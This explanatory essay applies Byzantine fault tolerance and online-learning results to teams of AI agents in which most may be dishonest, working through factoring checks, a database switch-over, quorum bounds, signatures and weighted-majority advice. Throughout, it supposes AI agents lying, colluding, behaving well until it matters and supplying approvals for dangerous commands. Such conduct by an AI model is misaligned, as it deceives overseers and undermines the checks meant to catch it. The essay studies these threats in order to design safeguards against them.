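# When checking lets an honest minority of AI agents prevail over a dishonest majority

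## Agreement, correctness and local checks

Byzantine fault tolerance is the branch of distributed computing that studies groups in which some members may fail in any way, including by lying and conspiring. It is named after a thought experiment in which the generals of a Byzantine army, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. Its protocols usually need more than two thirds of the members to be honest. Results in learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs improve from data and feedback, look more hopeful, because a learner that can test what it hears may do well even when nine in ten of its informants lie. Both fields now matter for AI because companies run language models in teams as agents (programs that plan and act over many steps), and an attacker, a fault or bad training may turn some of the agents against the rest.

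Suppose 10 of 100 AI agents are honest, but nobody knows which. The agents must find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is a given 270-digit number. The 90 dishonest agents all return the same wrong pair. Multiplying the two numbers once shows that the pair is wrong, no matter how many agents returned it.

Suppose the same 100 agents must instead agree on an hour at which they will all move a customer database from an old server to a new one. If they switch at different hours, they will write to different servers and the records will no longer match. The ninety dishonest agents argue for 02:00, or tell some agents 02:00 and others 03:00. An honest agent cannot calculate which hour is correct, because neither hour is more correct than the other.

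Real factoring claims have gone much like the first version. The RSA numbers are public challenge numbers, each the product of two large primes that are very hard to find. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* recounts that in September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu posted 130 digits on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could check that claim with one division, whether or not Lu was honest. The magazine asked whether Lu had really found the digits with "good old paper and pencil", which a stranger had no way to test.

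Sixteen days later, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work ran on idle graphics processors. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors. Anyone can partly check the result by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A laptop can multiply the full factors in well under a second, but finding factors takes far more work. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the search for the factors of RSA-250, the record in 2020, took 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines.

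### Agreement and validity

The switch-over requires agreement, meaning that all honest agents settle on the same decision. Agreement alone is easy to get. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) that a protocol achieves it if every process decides a preset value. If any hour would do, the operator could write 03:00 into all the agents beforehand, and the dishonest ones could not stop the honest ones from switching together. The task becomes hard once the hour has to depend on something the agents know, such as when each agent's queue of work is short.

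Validity ties the decision to the honest agents' inputs or, where there is one, to the truth. It comes in several strengths. Under strong validity, if all honest agents propose the same value, they may not decide on any other. So if all ten honest agents propose 03:00, they must switch at 03:00 whatever the other ninety send. Weak validity rules out other values only when every agent in the group is honest and all propose the same value, so it rules out nothing when ninety agents are dishonest.

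*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) requires that all loyal generals decide on the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues chose not to define a bad plan. Instead, they relied on a robust method such as a majority vote. A few traitors can tip the vote only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, and in that case neither option counts as bad. This reasoning fails with 90 traitors and 10 loyal generals, because the traitors can outvote the loyal generals even when the loyal generals are unanimous. Allowing some slack in the timing of the switch-over does not help either, because Lamport and colleagues proved that getting the generals to attack within ten minutes of one another is just as hard as reaching exact agreement.

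Factoring permits a kind of validity that doesn't depend on who proposed a value. *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) defines external validity by a test P that all processes know and can compute efficiently. An honest process decides a value v only if P(v) is true, so it does no harm if a dishonest process proposed v. In the factoring task, P checks that the two numbers in v are both larger than 1 and multiply to the given number.

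### What a local check can settle

A test is a local check when an agent can run it itself and no other agent can alter the result. Multiplying the factors is one example. An agent that receives the message "I have multiplied them and they are right" has only another report, which a dishonest agent can send without doing the multiplication. Agents can pass the factors themselves to one another, since each recipient can repeat the multiplication.

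Local checks sometimes also produce agreement. An RSA number has only one pair of factors, so honest agents that accept a pair all accept the same one, without a vote. This works only when there is a single right answer. Three honest agents asked to split 30 into two factors could return 2 × 15, 3 × 10 and 5 × 6, and all three answers would pass. In the switch-over, an agent can check that a proposed hour is inside the permitted maintenance window, which rules out noon but allows both 02:00 and 03:00.

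A check also cannot produce an answer that nobody has found. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to checkers that filter out wrong answers, and add that a checker has no correct answer to find when all the models converge on the same wrong one. At least one honest agent has to find the true pair and pass it on. If none does, the honest agents reject the false pair and give no answer. This is called abstention, and it is often the best result available.

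### The honest share and the safe ratio

The honest share, α, is the fraction of agents that are honest. For each honest agent there are (1 − α)/α dishonest ones. In the example α is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The safe ratio is the largest number of dishonest agents per honest agent at which a stated guarantee still holds. It is just under 1 for a majority vote in which all honest agents know the right answer, and just under one half for Byzantine agreement, which requires more than two-thirds of the agents to be honest.

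In the factoring task, no honest agent accepts a false pair at any ratio of dishonest to honest agents, because each one multiplies the pair itself. A stronger guarantee, that every honest agent ends up with the true pair, also requires an honest agent to complete the search and get a message through to the others. At 99 to 1, the only honest agent has to do the whole search itself, so keeping the stronger guarantee at a very high ratio can take a great deal of computation.

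### A check does not add votes

After all ten honest agents have checked by multiplying, the count is still 90 to 10, but none of them has any further reason to consult it. It is therefore imprecise to say that an honest minority with a check "outvotes" the majority. An overseer who keeps taking the most common answer will still get the false pair.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) analyzes what happens when checked answers go back into a vote, using a shared record with 16 slots, 14 of them wrong. An ordinary update picks a random slot and overwrites it with the majority of three reports drawn from the record. A check overwrites a random slot with the true value. When a fraction x of the slots is wrong, an ordinary update writes a wrong value with probability 3x² − 2x³, or 96% when 14 of 16 are wrong. With 90 wrong in 100, an agent that polls three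 colleagues would be wrong 97% of the time, compared with 90% for one that believes a single colleague at random.

Nine checks in a row bring the expected number of wrong slots just below eight, the tipping point. But Gupta found that it takes 23 checks for a 95% chance that the record ends up all correct once ordinary updates resume. Random checks often land on slots that are already correct, and near the tipping point the record can return to the wrong consensus by chance. Reading the true value once and writing it into all 16 slots would correct the whole record. In this model, copying the majority is enough to eliminate a correct answer, even without any dishonesty.

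Ninety AI agents can give the same false answer without conspiring. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled models 200 times on each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. On the problems where the most frequent answer was wrong, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65 to 87% of all wrong responses. On AIME, another set of competition problems, the figure was 20 to 63%. These were open models of modest size by current standards, but the pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A reliable check would have kept all of those right answers, even though some must have been lucky guesses.

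Agents can agree unanimously and still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, when all eight first-round answers agreed, they were wrong 79% of the time. On three easier sets, retrieved documents with counter-evidence overturned 14 to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous verdicts and only 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, with no new evidence, overturned none of 746 verdicts.

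### Honest agents and trusted ones

An honest agent follows the agreed procedure and reports what it finds. A dishonest (Byzantine) agent may do anything, including lying, colluding and behaving well until it matters. A trusted component is an agent, dataset, source or program that the overseer knows to be reliable. Ten agents in the example are honest, but none is trusted, because the overseer does not know any of them to be reliable.

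With one trusted agent the switch-over would be easy: that agent names the hour and the honest ones follow. Most results assume something harder, honest agents whom nobody can identify. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, put a price on this ignorance in a simple economy of favours. Two of N users meet at random in each round, and one may do the other a favour at a cost of 1, which brings the recipient 1 + ε on average. The actual benefit is either 0 or a larger amount ρ, so a user cannot tell a favour that failed by chance from one that never took place. If the honest users knew one another, they could trade favours only among themselves, and after kN rounds each would have gained αεk on average. Christiano's protocol secures them

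αεk − O(ρk^(2/3)/α)

without that knowledge, where O(…) stands for at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The loss grows more slowly than the gain, so in the long run it hardly counts, however many dishonest users there are. The long run may be very long, though. Setting the two terms equal shows that the guarantee turns positive only after a number of rounds per user proportional to 1/α⁶. With one honest user in ten that is a million times as many as in a wholly honest group. This is what the bound promises at worst, and actual performance may be better.

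Honest agents can also make the same mistake. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes AI validators that vote on whether to give an account write access to a live system. They all follow the voting protocol exactly and enough of them approve, but the change breaches the isolation that the system depends on. Since such validators may share a model, training data, prompts or tools, He and Yu argue that extra agents help only if they measurably reduce the chance of many making the same error. Checking a pair by multiplication exposes a false one whether the sender lied or made a mistake, even if many agents made the same mistake.

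### Four questions to put to every case

Some tasks require the group to reach a common decision, while others only require each agent to find a right answer. The switch-over requires a common decision, because an agent that switches alone achieves nothing, even if it picked an excellent hour. Factoring the number doesn't, since an agent can do it alone.

The outcome also depends on who has access to the truth. The 270-digit number is public, and arithmetic is the same for everyone. Where the only evidence is the agents' own inputs, dishonest agents can forge theirs. In *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings*, Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) attribute the classical limits on agreement to this ability to forge inputs. Once dishonest agents hold half the inputs, they can all claim the opposite of what the honest agents hold, and no protocol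 can guarantee a valid agreement. A reliable source that every agent can read and none can alter removes this obstacle, because an honest agent can read everything for itself if necessary. If the group instead relies on a few appointed agents to read the source and broadcast its contents, it may agree on a false value when those agents are dishonest.

The amount of work that checking takes also matters. One multiplication takes almost none, but ninety dishonest agents could send ninety different false pairs and force every honest agent to do ninety multiplications. Augustine and colleagues measure the work by the number of queries to the source, and try to keep that number low for each honest agent. In other settings, the only way to test advice is to follow it, so testing bad advice does damage. Learning theorists measure this damage as regret, which is how much worse a learner did than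 if it had followed the best single adviser or option throughout.

The last question is whether the check can be fooled. The false-pass rate q is the chance that a wrong or harmful answer passes the check, and the true-pass rate p is the chance that a right answer passes. Full multiplication has q = 0 and p = 1, but the tests available for most AI work are less reliable. Suppose an agent saves time by comparing only the last three digits, as in the sum above. If careless errors produce random pairs of numbers that, like the true factors, are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, about one pair in 400 passes, so q is about 1/400. A dishonest agent that knows about the shortcut can choose a false pair that always passes, which raises q to 1.

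## The Byzantine generals: agreement without a check

In the switch-over, the 100 agents can rely only on one another's messages. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) works out how many honest members such a group needs to reach agreement. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had in mind the redundant processors of a fault-tolerant computer, which must agree on the time or on a sensor reading.

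In their version, each processor holds a private value and can send messages to every other processor. At the end, all honest processors must hold the same list of everyone's values. The list must contain the true value for each honest processor, but its entries for dishonest processors can be anything. The honest processors can then reach the same decision by applying the same fixed rule to the list, such as taking the median.

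Two years later, Lamport and colleagues introduced the generals, breaking the list down into separate broadcasts in which a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In the switch-over, each of the 100 agents would take a turn as commander and send the hour it prefers.

### Why three agents cannot tolerate one traitor

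In a group of three processors, a faulty one can prevent the other two from agreeing by giving them different accounts. Before Pease and colleagues published this result, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, because two good processors can outvote a bad one.

Suppose a loyal lieutenant receives 02:00 from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports receiving 03:00. If the other lieutenant is lying, the loyal one must obey the commander's 02:00. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different hours, the loyal lieutenant sees the same messages, so it again obeys 02:00. The other lieutenant, who is loyal in this case, obeys 03:00 by the same reasoning, and the two act at different hours.

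Lamport and colleagues told readers to be very suspicious of this argument, although its conclusion is correct, because informal reasoning about such protocols often goes wrong. The argument covers only a single exchange of messages, and a longer conversation might conceivably expose the liar. A proof by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, explained on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), covers conversations of any length.

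Assume that some protocol gives three agents A, B and C both agreement and strong validity despite one traitor. Make a second copy of each agent's program and call the copies A′, B′ and C′. Start A, B and C with 02:00 and the copies with 03:00, then connect the six programs in a ring:

A – B – C – A′ – B′ – C′ – back to A

Each program has the two neighbours it expects. A, for instance, exchanges messages with one B and one C, so it cannot detect that the ring has six members. A traitor can simulate this ring by running four of the six programs on its own computer and leaving two neighbouring places to the honest agents. There are three cases.

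1. A and B are honest and both hold 02:00. The traitor C runs C, A′, B′ and C′. Since all honest agents hold 02:00, strong validity forces A and B to decide on 02:00.
2. B and C are honest and both hold 03:00, so they take the places of B′ and C′. The traitor A runs the other four programs. Strong validity forces B and C to decide on 03:00.
3. A is honest and holds 02:00, while C is honest and holds 03:00. They take the places of A and C′, and the traitor B runs the rest. A receives exactly the messages it received in case 1, so it decides on 02:00. C receives exactly the messages it received in case 2, so it decides on 03:00.

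In case 3 two honest agents decide differently, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol gives agreement. Roughgarden (2021) explains the intuition in his lecture notes. An honest agent may be able to deduce that one of the other two is lying, but not which one, because either could be framing the other. The proof also rules out randomised protocols that fail with only a small constant probability.

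### From three agents to 3f + 1

Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger groups by having three generals each simulate a third of the group. Suppose a protocol let 99 agents reach agreement despite 33 traitors. Three generals could then each simulate 33 of the agents. One traitorous general would corrupt only 33 agents, which the protocol tolerates, so the three generals could reach agreement despite one traitor. The ring proof shows that this is impossible, so no such protocol exists.

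The same argument works whenever traitors make up a third of the group or more. A group of n agents can therefore tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. Four agents can tolerate one traitor, and 100 agents can tolerate 33, far fewer than the 90 in the running example.

Four agents are also enough to reach agreement despite one traitor. The commander sends an hour to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three hours it now holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true hour twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, and at most one false hour, so the majority is the true hour. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants may receive different hours, but they are all loyal and pass them on correctly. All three then hold the same three hours and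 apply the same rule, so they reach the same result.

With more traitors, the lieutenants must also report what others reported to them, and so on for f + 1 rounds. The number of messages can reach (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1), which for 100 agents and 33 traitors is about 10⁶⁵. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, cut this to at most a constant times n⁵ messages, in 4f + 4 rounds. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, proved that to tolerate f traitors, a deterministic protocol needs at least on the order of f² messages in the worst case, unless some preset decision is always acceptable.

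### Overlapping groups, safety and liveness

Many practical protocols act on a proposal only when a large enough group of agents, called a quorum, has approved it. With 100 agents and up to 33 traitors, the quorum is 67. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, and at most 33 of those can be dishonest, so at least one is honest. An honest agent does not approve two conflicting hours, so 02:00 and 03:00 cannot both collect 67 approvals. Pease and colleagues used this argument in 1980.

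A smaller quorum would not be safe, because two groups of 66 may share only 32 agents, all of them dishonest. A larger quorum might never form, because the 33 dishonest agents can refuse to vote, leaving only the 67 honest ones.

These two failures correspond to the two properties engineers require of such a protocol. Safety means that honest agents never make conflicting decisions, and liveness means that they eventually decide. For a quorum of q agents, safety requires the overlap of any two quorums, which is at least 2q − n, to exceed f. Liveness requires q to be no larger than n − f, the number of agents sure to answer. Both conditions can hold only if 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f.

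With 90 dishonest agents, a safe quorum needs 96 approvals, and the dishonest agents can block every decision by staying silent. A quorum of ten would let the honest agents decide alone, but the dishonest agents could then pass any number of conflicting decisions, since nothing stops them from voting more than once.

### What signatures change

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and that anyone can verify. Signatures defeat the trick in the ring proof because the traitor C has to run copies of A's and B's programs to deceive them, and it cannot produce the signatures that the copies' messages should carry. Signatures also expose a commander who sends 02:00 to one lieutenant and 03:00 to the other. He has signed both orders, so the lieutenants can compare them, recognise him as a traitor and fall back on a default.

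With signatures, Dolev and Strong's broadcast works with any number of traitors, provided that messages arrive within a known time. It proceeds as follows:

- In round 1, the sender signs its value and sends it to everyone.
- In round k, an agent accepts a value only if it carries k different valid signatures, starting with the sender's.
- An agent that accepts a value adds its own signature and forwards it to everyone in the next round. It does this for at most two values, because two are enough to prove that the sender cheated.
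- After f + 1 rounds, an agent that has accepted exactly one value decides on it. An agent that has accepted none, or more than one, records a sender fault.

Decentralized Thoughts shows why the required number of signatures must rise. If the sender's signature were always enough, a dishonest sender could stay silent until the last round and then show its value to a single honest agent, too late for that agent to pass it on. Under Dolev and Strong's rule, a value that arrives in round f + 1 carries f + 1 signatures. At most f of them belong to traitors, so an honest agent must have signed the value earlier and sent it to everyone. An honest agent that accepts a value before the last round still has time to forward it.

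Dolev and Strong also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, or 91 rounds with 90 traitors, even if the traitors only fail to pass messages on. After the last round, the honest agents can be sure that they have all heard the same thing. That is the sender's real preference if the sender is honest, but if it is dishonest, they may all have accepted the same bad hour.

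### Why a dishonest half can imitate an honest half

Each agent could broadcast its preferred hour, and the agents could then choose the hour that most of them named. According to Katz's lecture notes, this gives Byzantine agreement when fewer than half of the agents are dishonest. If all the honest agents name 03:00, 03:00 has a majority. With signatures and known message times, 100 agents can therefore tolerate 49 dishonest ones instead of 33.

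No protocol with strong validity can tolerate 50 dishonest agents out of 100. Suppose 50 agents name 02:00, the other 50 name 03:00, and all 100 follow the protocol perfectly. If only the agents naming 02:00 are honest and the others are pretending to prefer 03:00, strong validity requires the honest agents to decide on 02:00. If only the agents naming 03:00 are honest, they must decide on 03:00. It is also possible that all 100 are honest and differ. The messages are identical in all three situations, so each agent must act the same way in all of them. Half of the agents will therefore decide on 02:00 and half on 03:00, even when all of them are honest and should agree.

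Signatures make no difference here, because the dishonest agents don't forge anyone's signature. They invent preferences and sign them with their own keys. A preference exists only inside the agent that holds it, so the other agents have no record to check it against. Augustine and colleagues attribute the classical limits to this forging of inputs.

If 90 of 100 agents are dishonest, they could form nine groups of ten that imitate the honest group, with each of the ten groups unanimously favouring a different hour. Any of the groups could be the honest one, so the protocol would have to satisfy all ten.

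### What the bounds assume about time

The limit of 33 traitors for unsigned messages holds even in a synchronous system, where every message arrives within a known time. Signed broadcast depends on that time limit, because an agent must reject a value that arrives in round 3 with only two signatures. This is reasonable only if messages from honest agents are never late.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied systems in which a time limit exists but nobody knows it, or in which a known limit takes effect only at some unknown moment. They proved that n must then exceed 3f even with signatures. Decentralized Thoughts gives a short proof, illustrated here with 99 agents in three groups of 33. The first group holds 02:00, the third holds 03:00, and the middle group is dishonest. The middle group acts towards the first as if it held 02:00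 and towards the third as if it held 03:00, while the network delays all messages between the first and third groups. The first group cannot tell whether the third has crashed, and it cannot wait forever for a crashed group, so it decides on 02:00. The third group decides on 03:00 for the same reason. The dishonest agents have signed contradictory statements, but the honest groups can compare them only after deciding.

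For a group of 100 agents, the limits are as follows.

| Task | Message timing | Signatures | Most dishonest agents tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, or agreement with strong validity | Known limit | No | 33 |
| Broadcast | Known limit | Yes | Any number |
| Agreement with strong validity | Known limit | Yes | 49 |
| Agreement with strong validity | Limit unknown or not yet in effect | With or without | 33 |
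| Broadcast | Limit unknown or not yet in effect | With or without | None |

Broadcast fails in the last row because the lieutenants cannot tell a commander who has crashed from a loyal one whose order is late. If no order arrives, they must eventually decide without one, and may then disobey an order that was still on its way.

If message delays have no limit, a single crash can defeat any deterministic protocol. Randomised protocols can still reach agreement with just under a third of the agents dishonest, according to Decentralized Thoughts (2021).

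Castro and Liskov designed the protocol in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (PBFT) so that late messages can delay a decision but cannot cause two conflicting ones. They reasoned that an attacker usually finds it easier to slow down honest machines than to take them over. Similar caution makes sense for AI agents, since one may answer in a second and another may spend an hour running tests. A team can set a deadline, but as Dwork and colleagues point out, a deadline that is too short makes honest members count as faulty, and the protocol's guarantees do not cover faulty members.

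### What ninety traitors leave standing

Suppose the 100 agents sign their messages, and every message arrives within a second. If all the agents broadcast their preferred hours at the same time, the 91 rounds take about a minute and a half. All ten honest agents then hold the same list of 100 entries. Their own ten entries are 03:00, because nobody could alter them, and the other ninety are 02:00. The honest agents apply whatever rule the operator fixed beforehand, so they switch at the same hour and write to the same server.

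But the dishonest agents may well have chosen that hour. A majority rule selects 02:00, and no other rule can guarantee that the honest agents' choice prevails, because the list would look the same if the honest agents were ten of those who named 02:00.

The operator can limit the damage by having honest agents ignore any hour outside the maintenance window. *Make Every Word Count* (2022) notes that external validity, of which this is a form, requires only n > f, so a single honest agent is enough. If every hour in the window is harmless, the dishonest agents gain little by choosing among them. The operator could also pick one agent at random in advance and have only that agent broadcast an hour. The honest agents would still switch together if they had a default for when the sender is faulty, and the hour would come from an honest agent one time in ten.

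Without a known time limit, even this is impossible. In their work on validity, Civit and colleagues showed that when n is at most 3f, a protocol can satisfy only those validity rules that some fixed decision always meets. The operator could satisfy any such rule by writing that decision, such as 03:00, into every agent beforehand.

Agents that were not listening throughout pose a further problem. Suppose an honest agent crashes, restarts at 01:30 and asks which hour the group chose. Whether the others accepted a signed value depended on the round in which it arrived, and they cannot prove to the restarted agent when that was. The ninety dishonest agents can therefore present a false history of the whole procedure. Some papers claim security with 99% of participants dishonest, while others prove that no protocol is secure beyond 50%. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar,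 Tas and colleagues, 2024) traces this apparent contradiction to different assumptions about observers. The 99% figure applies to observers who are always online and can pass messages on to one another.

Sridhar and colleagues worked out separate limits for safety and liveness with other kinds of observers. If observers can only listen, the fractions of dishonest agents tolerated for safety and for liveness must add to less than 1. A protocol that stays safe with 90 dishonest agents out of 100 can guarantee progress only if nine or fewer are dishonest. This limit holds because dishonest agents can act out two complete, plausible runs of the protocol and show a different one to each observer.

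Observers who are sometimes offline but can relay messages do better. One protocol keeps them safe with up to 99% of the agents dishonest, but guarantees progress only while fewer than half are. In the example, the restarted agent would not settle on an hour that conflicts with the others', but the dishonest agents could keep it from learning any hour. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes a protocol with similar limits that can resume progress after a temporary dishonest majority ends.

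### AI tasks that need a common decision

AI agents face the same problem when they make changes to a shared record. Suppose a team's budget holds $100, and two agents each ask to spend $80. The budget covers either purchase but not both, so the one that comes first should go through. If each agent keeps its own copy of the budget and they process the requests in different orders, their copies will show different purchases. An agent can check that a purchase fits the budget, but no check can determine which request should come first. A central database that everyone trusts could set the order. Without one, the agents need a protocol that makes every honest agent apply the same changes in the same order.

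deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, give other examples of this kind, such as self-driving vehicles that must agree on which one crosses an intersection first, and drones that must agree on a formation. Their proposal goes beyond coordination, though. They want critical AI systems to consist of 3f + 1 separate modules, each receiving the same input and proposing an action, with a protocol such as PBFT to choose among the proposals. One module acts as leader and proposes an action. The others tell one another what they received, and they commit to it only once 2f + 1 modules support the same proposal. If the leader fails to win support, the modules replace it. Tolerating one faulty module requires four modules and therefore about four times the computation.

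deVadoss and Artzt did not build or test such a system, and some details need care. They also discuss a design with five modules, one of which may be faulty, and suggest acting when "at least 3 (or 4)" approve. Three is not enough. Two groups of three out of five may have only one module in common, and if that module is the faulty one, it can approve two conflicting actions.

The larger difficulty is that the guarantee assumes no more than f modules fail at once. Suppose each of four modules fails on 5% of inputs. If the failures are independent, two or more modules fail together on about 1.4% of inputs. If the modules are copies of one model and fail on the same inputs, all four fail together on 5%, so the extra copies provide no protection. Castro and Liskov acknowledged that their method cannot mask a software error that occurs in every copy.

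deVadoss and Artzt recognise this problem. They recommend modules with different designs, training data and hardware, and cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran identical software while a fifth ran software that programmers had written independently. They also warn that modules with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and present their architecture as an addition to alignment work.

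One of their examples shows how much the protocol depends on faults being independent. Four of a car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt assume that the fifth module is mistaken. But unlike the order of cars at an intersection, what the object is has a true answer. If the same flaw misled the other four modules, the protocol will carry out their error. And in a system of 100 modules with only ten honest ones, the dishonest modules could by themselves supply the 67 approvals needed for a dangerous command.

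## Advisers judged by their record

Once the car has driven on, its operator can find out whether the object was a plastic bag or a person, and so which modules were wrong. This is too late for that decision, but over many decisions an operator can learn which modules to believe, even if most of them are dishonest.

Suppose the operator of an online shop decides every evening whether to rent a second server for the next day. Each of the 100 agents advises yes or no. The next day's traffic shows which advice was right, whatever the operator did. Suppose for now that the ten honest agents are always right.

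### The halving rule

The operator keeps a list of agents, follows the majority of those on it, and removes every agent that turns out to be wrong. When the operator makes a mistake, at least half of the agents on the list gave the wrong advice, so the list shrinks by at least half. After m mistakes, at most 100/2^m agents remain. The ten honest agents always stay on the list, so 100/2^m must be at least 10, and m can be at most 3. If only one agent is always right, the limit is 6 mistakes, because 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 100.

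The dishonest agents can cause all three mistakes only if they take turns lying. If all ninety lie on the first evening, they cause one mistake and the operator removes them all. They do better if 51 lie first and outvote the other 49. Of the 49 that remain, 25 lie next and outvote 24, and then 13 outvote 11. That leaves ten honest agents and one dishonest agent, which can't outvote them.

In general, the operator makes at most log₂(1/α) mistakes, however long the process runs. An attacker who doubles the size of the pool by adding dishonest agents raises this limit by only one. With ten reliable agents among a million, the operator would make at most 16 mistakes. The safe ratio therefore has no upper limit, provided the operator can tolerate the mistakes.

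Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, trace this rule to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in the early 1970s. The rule succeeds where voting on the switch-over hour failed, because the operator can compare the advice with the traffic. A dishonest agent can stay on the list only by giving correct advice, which does no harm.

### Advisers who sometimes err

The halving rule removes an agent for an honest error just as it does for a lie. Traffic forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the operator will have removed all ten honest agents once each has made one mistake.

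Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm reduces an agent's influence instead. Every agent starts with a weight of 1, and the operator follows the side with the larger total weight. After each mistake, the operator multiplies each wrong agent's weight by a fixed number β between 0 and 1.

The proof compares two estimates of the total weight. Suppose k of the n agents make at most m mistakes each. Whenever the operator errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. After M mistakes by the operator, it is at most n((1 + β)/2)^M. But the k good agents alone still hold at least kβ^m. Combining the two gives

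M ≤ [log(n/k) + m log(1/β)] / log(2/(1 + β)).

With ten honest agents among 100 and β = ½, the operator makes at most about 8 + 2.41m mistakes. If each honest agent errs at most 20 times in 1,000 days, the operator errs at most 56 times, whatever the other ninety do. The bound also holds if m is the average number of mistakes among the ten, so one honest agent with a faulty data feed does little damage.

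A milder penalty of β = 0.9 gives a limit of about 45 + 2.05m. This limit is better only if the honest agents err more than about 100 times each. The factor multiplying m never falls below 2, because the dishonest agents can put slightly more than half of the weight on the wrong side each time. An operator who instead follows one agent picked at random, with probability proportional to its weight, would err only about half the time in such cases. Littlestone and Warmuth proved that this random version can bring the long-run error rate arbitrarily close to that of the best agent.

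An agent's reliability can also change, for example when a company updates the model behind it. To handle this, Littlestone and Warmuth stop cutting an agent's weight once it falls below a set fraction of the average, so that an agent that becomes reliable can regain influence quickly. Each time the best agent changes, the number of mistakes grows by an amount proportional to log n. A dishonest agent can also regain influence this way by behaving well for a while.

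### Learners who share their experience

Now suppose each of the 100 agents runs its own shop and chooses every day among 1,000 forecasting programs. The agents could find the best program sooner by sharing what they learn, but ninety of them may post false results.

Christiano (2016) studies this problem in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, where he calls the agents users and the programs experts. In each round one user picks an expert, suffers that expert's loss, and sees what every other expert's loss would have been. All losses lie between −1 and 1. The user can then post all these losses on a public board, where a dishonest user may post anything.

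Christiano measures the honest users' regret against the best single expert they could all have followed throughout. The table gives the regret per honest user after each has made k decisions, omitting constant factors and smaller terms. M is the number of experts and h is the number of honest users.

| How honest users learn | Regret per honest user | With M = 1,000, h = 10 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
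| Each alone | √(k log M) | 2.6√k |
| Sharing, with honest users known | √(k (log M)/h) | 0.8√k |
| Sharing, with honest users unknown (α below ½) | √(k[(log M)/h + log(1/α)]) | 1.7√k |

In this example, the honest users get about half the benefit they would get from knowing one another. Regret grows only with the square root of k, so the loss per decision shrinks towards zero in all three cases.

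An obvious way to shut out the liars would be to make a copy of each expert for every possible set of users, and have each copy advise only its own set. One of the copies would then serve exactly the honest users. But 100 users form about 10³⁰ sets, far too many to compute with. Christiano's solution is to have each expert learn which users to advise. A round works as follows:

1. A user arrives, and each expert sets its readiness to advise that user, between 0 and 1, on the basis of past results with the same user.
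2. The algorithm multiplies each expert's readiness by its overall weight and picks an expert at random, with chances proportional to these products.
3. The user posts the losses. An expert gains weight if it did better than the average of this random choice and loses weight if it did worse, in proportion to its readiness.
4. Each expert becomes readier to advise this user if advising would have raised its weight, and less ready if not.

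Suppose a dishonest user keeps reporting terrible results for the best expert. The expert loses some weight at first, but it soon stops advising that user, after which the false reports hardly affect it. Its weight therefore grows almost as fast as if it had advised only the honest users. That growth has a limit, because an expert that already holds nearly all the weight cannot do much better than the average. So the honest users' results cannot stay far behind those of their best expert.

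Even reports that cancel out can do harm. If one report multiplies an expert's weight by 1 + ε and the next by 1 − ε, together they multiply it by 1 − ε², a small loss. Christiano's full algorithm counts this loss as a harm of advising, so experts also withdraw from users whose reports keep cancelling out.

### The price of finding one's camp

The term log(1/α) arises because users don't know who is honest. Suppose the 100 users form ten camps of ten, and a different expert is best for each camp. Even a user with a complete list of the camps must find out which one it belongs to. That is as hard as choosing among ten experts, and leads to a regret of about √(k log 10). If each camp has size αN, there are 1/α camps, so log 10 becomes log(1/α). Christiano concludes that no algorithm can avoid this regret in such a case.

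The switch-over had the same structure, with nine groups of dishonest agents imitating the honest one, but an honest agent there had only messages to go by. In this setting, an honest agent also has its own losses, which no other user can alter, so it can look for the group whose reports fit them without ever having to establish who is honest. The guarantee holds for every group of users at once, including a group that merely has unusual needs.

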